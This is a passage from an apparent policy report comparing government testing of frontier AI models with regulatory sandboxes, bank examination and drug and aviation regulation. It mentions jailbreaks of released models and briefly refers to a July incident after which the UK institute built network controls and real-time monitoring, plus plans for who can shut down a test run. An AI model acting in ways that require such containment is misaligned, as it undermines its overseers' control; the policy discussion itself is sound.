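There is little sign that testing protects a developer from later restrictions. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval before releasing the model on June 9. The export controls came three days later. That person's account is hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios, unless the government approved the launch and changed its mind after hearing about the jailbreak. OpenAI had also shown GPT-5.6 to the government before officials asked for a limited release.

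Both developers that officials are known to have held back had cooperated with them first. The record still doesn't show whether cooperation makes a block more or less likely. Early access may give officials time to object, but the companies that cooperate also tend to have the strongest models, which worry officials most.

Lawyers advising companies see it differently. HSF Kramer sees significant risk in not participating, and Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that the scheme may be close to compulsory in practice because refusing could damage a developer's reputation and attract national security scrutiny. The reputational argument seems stronger because it does not depend on officials treating tested models more leniently.

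After the export controls, Anthropic promised the US government early access to models and safeguards, information about jailbreaks and misuse, and dedicated resources for joint research, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Much of this resembles its 2024 agreement with the US center, but the dedicated resources appear to be new. In September, American organisations reportedly got early access to Mythos 5.1, but the UK institute did not. Developers may put more effort into working with a government that can stop their releases and have less left for other governments.

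### Case staff, entry criteria and a published process

Sandbox participants said that advice from case officers saved them time. A testing body could likewise assign each developer one contact who knows the company's confidentiality terms, engineers and release schedule, so that the two sides would not have to start again with every model. A center as small as the American one could probably do this only if the contacts also ran tests.

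Sandbox case officers help firms design their own tests. That part of the job would have to change for model testing, because a developer that helped choose the tests could steer testers away from its model's weaknesses. The testing body's contact person should arrange access and pass on the developer's technical advice, but leave the choice of tests to colleagues.

Clear entry criteria are useful in both sandboxes and model testing, but they serve almost opposite purposes. The Financial Conduct Authority's criteria kept out firms that didn't need its sandbox. A testing body needs criteria that cover the most dangerous models, including those whose developers would rather not submit them. A voluntary scheme can't enforce such criteria, but publishing them makes it easier to notice when a developer stays out.

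The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations shows how a public criterion could work. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) objects that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it. This matters less for frontier testing, which is aimed at those same developers. A bigger weakness is that computing is only a rough guide to danger. The secret American cyber threshold measures danger more directly, but developers can't be sure whether their models cross it. A government could use both, with a simple public threshold to determine when developers contact the testers and a classified one to determine how closely the testers examine the model.

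Publishing the process is the sandbox lesson that needs the least change to work for model testing. A government can explain how to submit a model, who will examine it and how long this should take without revealing the test questions. The White House has kept its framework private. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, objected in a post that Nolan quotes: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

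A published process may matter more for frontier models than for financial products, because a developer that learns the rules in a private meeting can't be sure its rivals will have to wait as long.

### Exit, feedback and capture

After a successful sandbox test, a firm can seek a full licence. This works less well for frontier models, because someone may find a new jailbreak within days of a model's release. While a regulator can reasonably promise not to punish a small trial of a payment service, no government could safely promise not to intervene once it has tested a frontier model.

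The government can still tell the developer in writing when the test ended, which version it covered and what new evidence would reopen the matter. Anthropic apparently had approval for Fable 5 but couldn't rely on it for even a week. A written statement would not have prevented the export controls, but it could have made the scope of the approval clear.

The test itself also needs an exit plan. After the July incident, the UK institute began building new network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier. Testers should also decide in advance which model actions will end a run and who can shut it down at night or on weekends.

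The British and American testing bodies mostly cannot use their results to change the rules. Malaysia's central bank could test remote identity checks and then change its own rule for every money-transfer company. The UK institute and the US center can advise and write guidance, but they cannot make binding rules for developers. Their findings have mainly led individual developers to fix the models tested. Testers could share general lessons with other developers, but confidentiality limits how much they can say about an unreleased model.

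Companies can do some of this among themselves. Fox Business reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a framework for assessing jailbreaks and deciding how developers should respond. This could spread good practice quickly, but the companies would be setting the standards for judging their own failures.

The EU is better placed to turn test results into rules, because the body that evaluates models also supervises the companies. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for continual experimentation and learning by regulators, and argues that this makes the rules less stable. Companies have good reason to want predictable rules, but some instability is probably worth accepting because models improve so quickly that fixed rules would suit them poorly.

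Capture, when a public body starts serving the interests of the companies it oversees, is a greater danger in model testing than in a sandbox. A financial regulator loses little by turning down any one start-up, but a voluntary testing body needs every large developer to keep giving it access, and its staff may hope to work for one of them. Sandboxes usually guard against capture by selecting applicants fairly. That doesn't reduce a testing body's dependence on developers, so testers also need conflict-of-interest rules and the freedom to publish criticism.

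Other parts of government can also put pressure on the testers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the US center as an independent division of the Commerce Department. Rules designed only to limit companies' influence would not protect the center's findings from White House officials who want good news about American technology.

### The AI Act's own sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU AI Act also requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, though not for testing frontier models. A company can use the sandbox to develop, train and test an innovative AI system for a limited time, following a plan and under an authority's supervision. A company with software for screening job applicants, for instance, could find out whether the software met the Act's requirements before selling it.

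Companies that join a sandbox under the EU AI Act get less in return than they did from the British financial sandbox, which could give them permission to trade. Article 57 protects them from administrative fines if they follow the sandbox plan and act in good faith, but they remain liable for any harm they cause. Verfassungsblog adds that they get no tax relief or similar economic benefit, and expects such sandboxes to have trouble attracting participants.

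Member states originally had until August 2, 2026, to open their sandboxes. The digital omnibus moved that deadline to August 2, 2027, according to the law firm VdA. Forkast reports that the omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026.

Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites a count by the European Parliament's research service in which only Spain had a working AI sandbox in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems. The count is more than a year old, so other countries may have opened sandboxes since.

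There appears to be no EU-wide figure for sandbox staff. Forkast reports that in June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that oversee the AI Act, and a country that hasn't chosen an authority is unlikely to have hired sandbox staff. Jeník and Duff thought three to five people were enough for most financial sandboxes. At that rate, 27 countries would need 81 to 135 people, and the upper figure is almost as many as the whole AI Office employs. The countries would also have to borrow experts from other departments and recruit from the same small group of European AI specialists as the AI Office.

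The omnibus also created an EU-level sandbox, which the AI Office will run. Start-ups, small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger firms get priority. The sandbox could help companies that would struggle with different rules in each country, but it is not aimed at the developers of the most powerful models.

EU governments are also promoting sandboxes in other industries. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) describes a September proposal from the Commission as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. On December 4, member states agreed on common principles that allow sandboxes to include temporary exemptions from legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). These sandboxes make it easier to bring a product to market, whereas testing a frontier model for dangerous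 abilities may reveal a reason to keep it off the market.

The Act also treats the two separately in law, regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025). If the company with the recruitment software had built it on an OpenAI model, a national sandbox could check whether the software treated applicants fairly. That check would not show whether the underlying model could break into a computer network, and the company might not have access to a version of the model without safeguards.

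For frontier models, the EU relies on the AI Office's powers to demand access and run evaluations. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the office's evaluation unit at 36 staff. The US center could afford about the same number of posts, but the AI Office also has to enforce the law.

### Closer comparisons from other industries

Bank examination is a closer match than a sandbox in some ways. Examiners return to a large bank year after year, see records that the public doesn't, and deal with a rich company that is already in business. Anthropic made this comparison when it gave METR staff continuing access, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't send its examiners away. Drug regulation is closer to a law that requires approval before release. In 2017, the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency for algorithms similar to the US Food and Drug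 Administration (FDA). Fees from drug companies pay for many of the FDA's reviewers, and a similar fee could help fund model testers, though it might make them more dependent on industry. Speed would be a problem, because a standard drug review takes about ten months and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Aviation shows the risk of relying too much on a company's own tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work, and it did not fully understand the flight-control software involved in two Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people.
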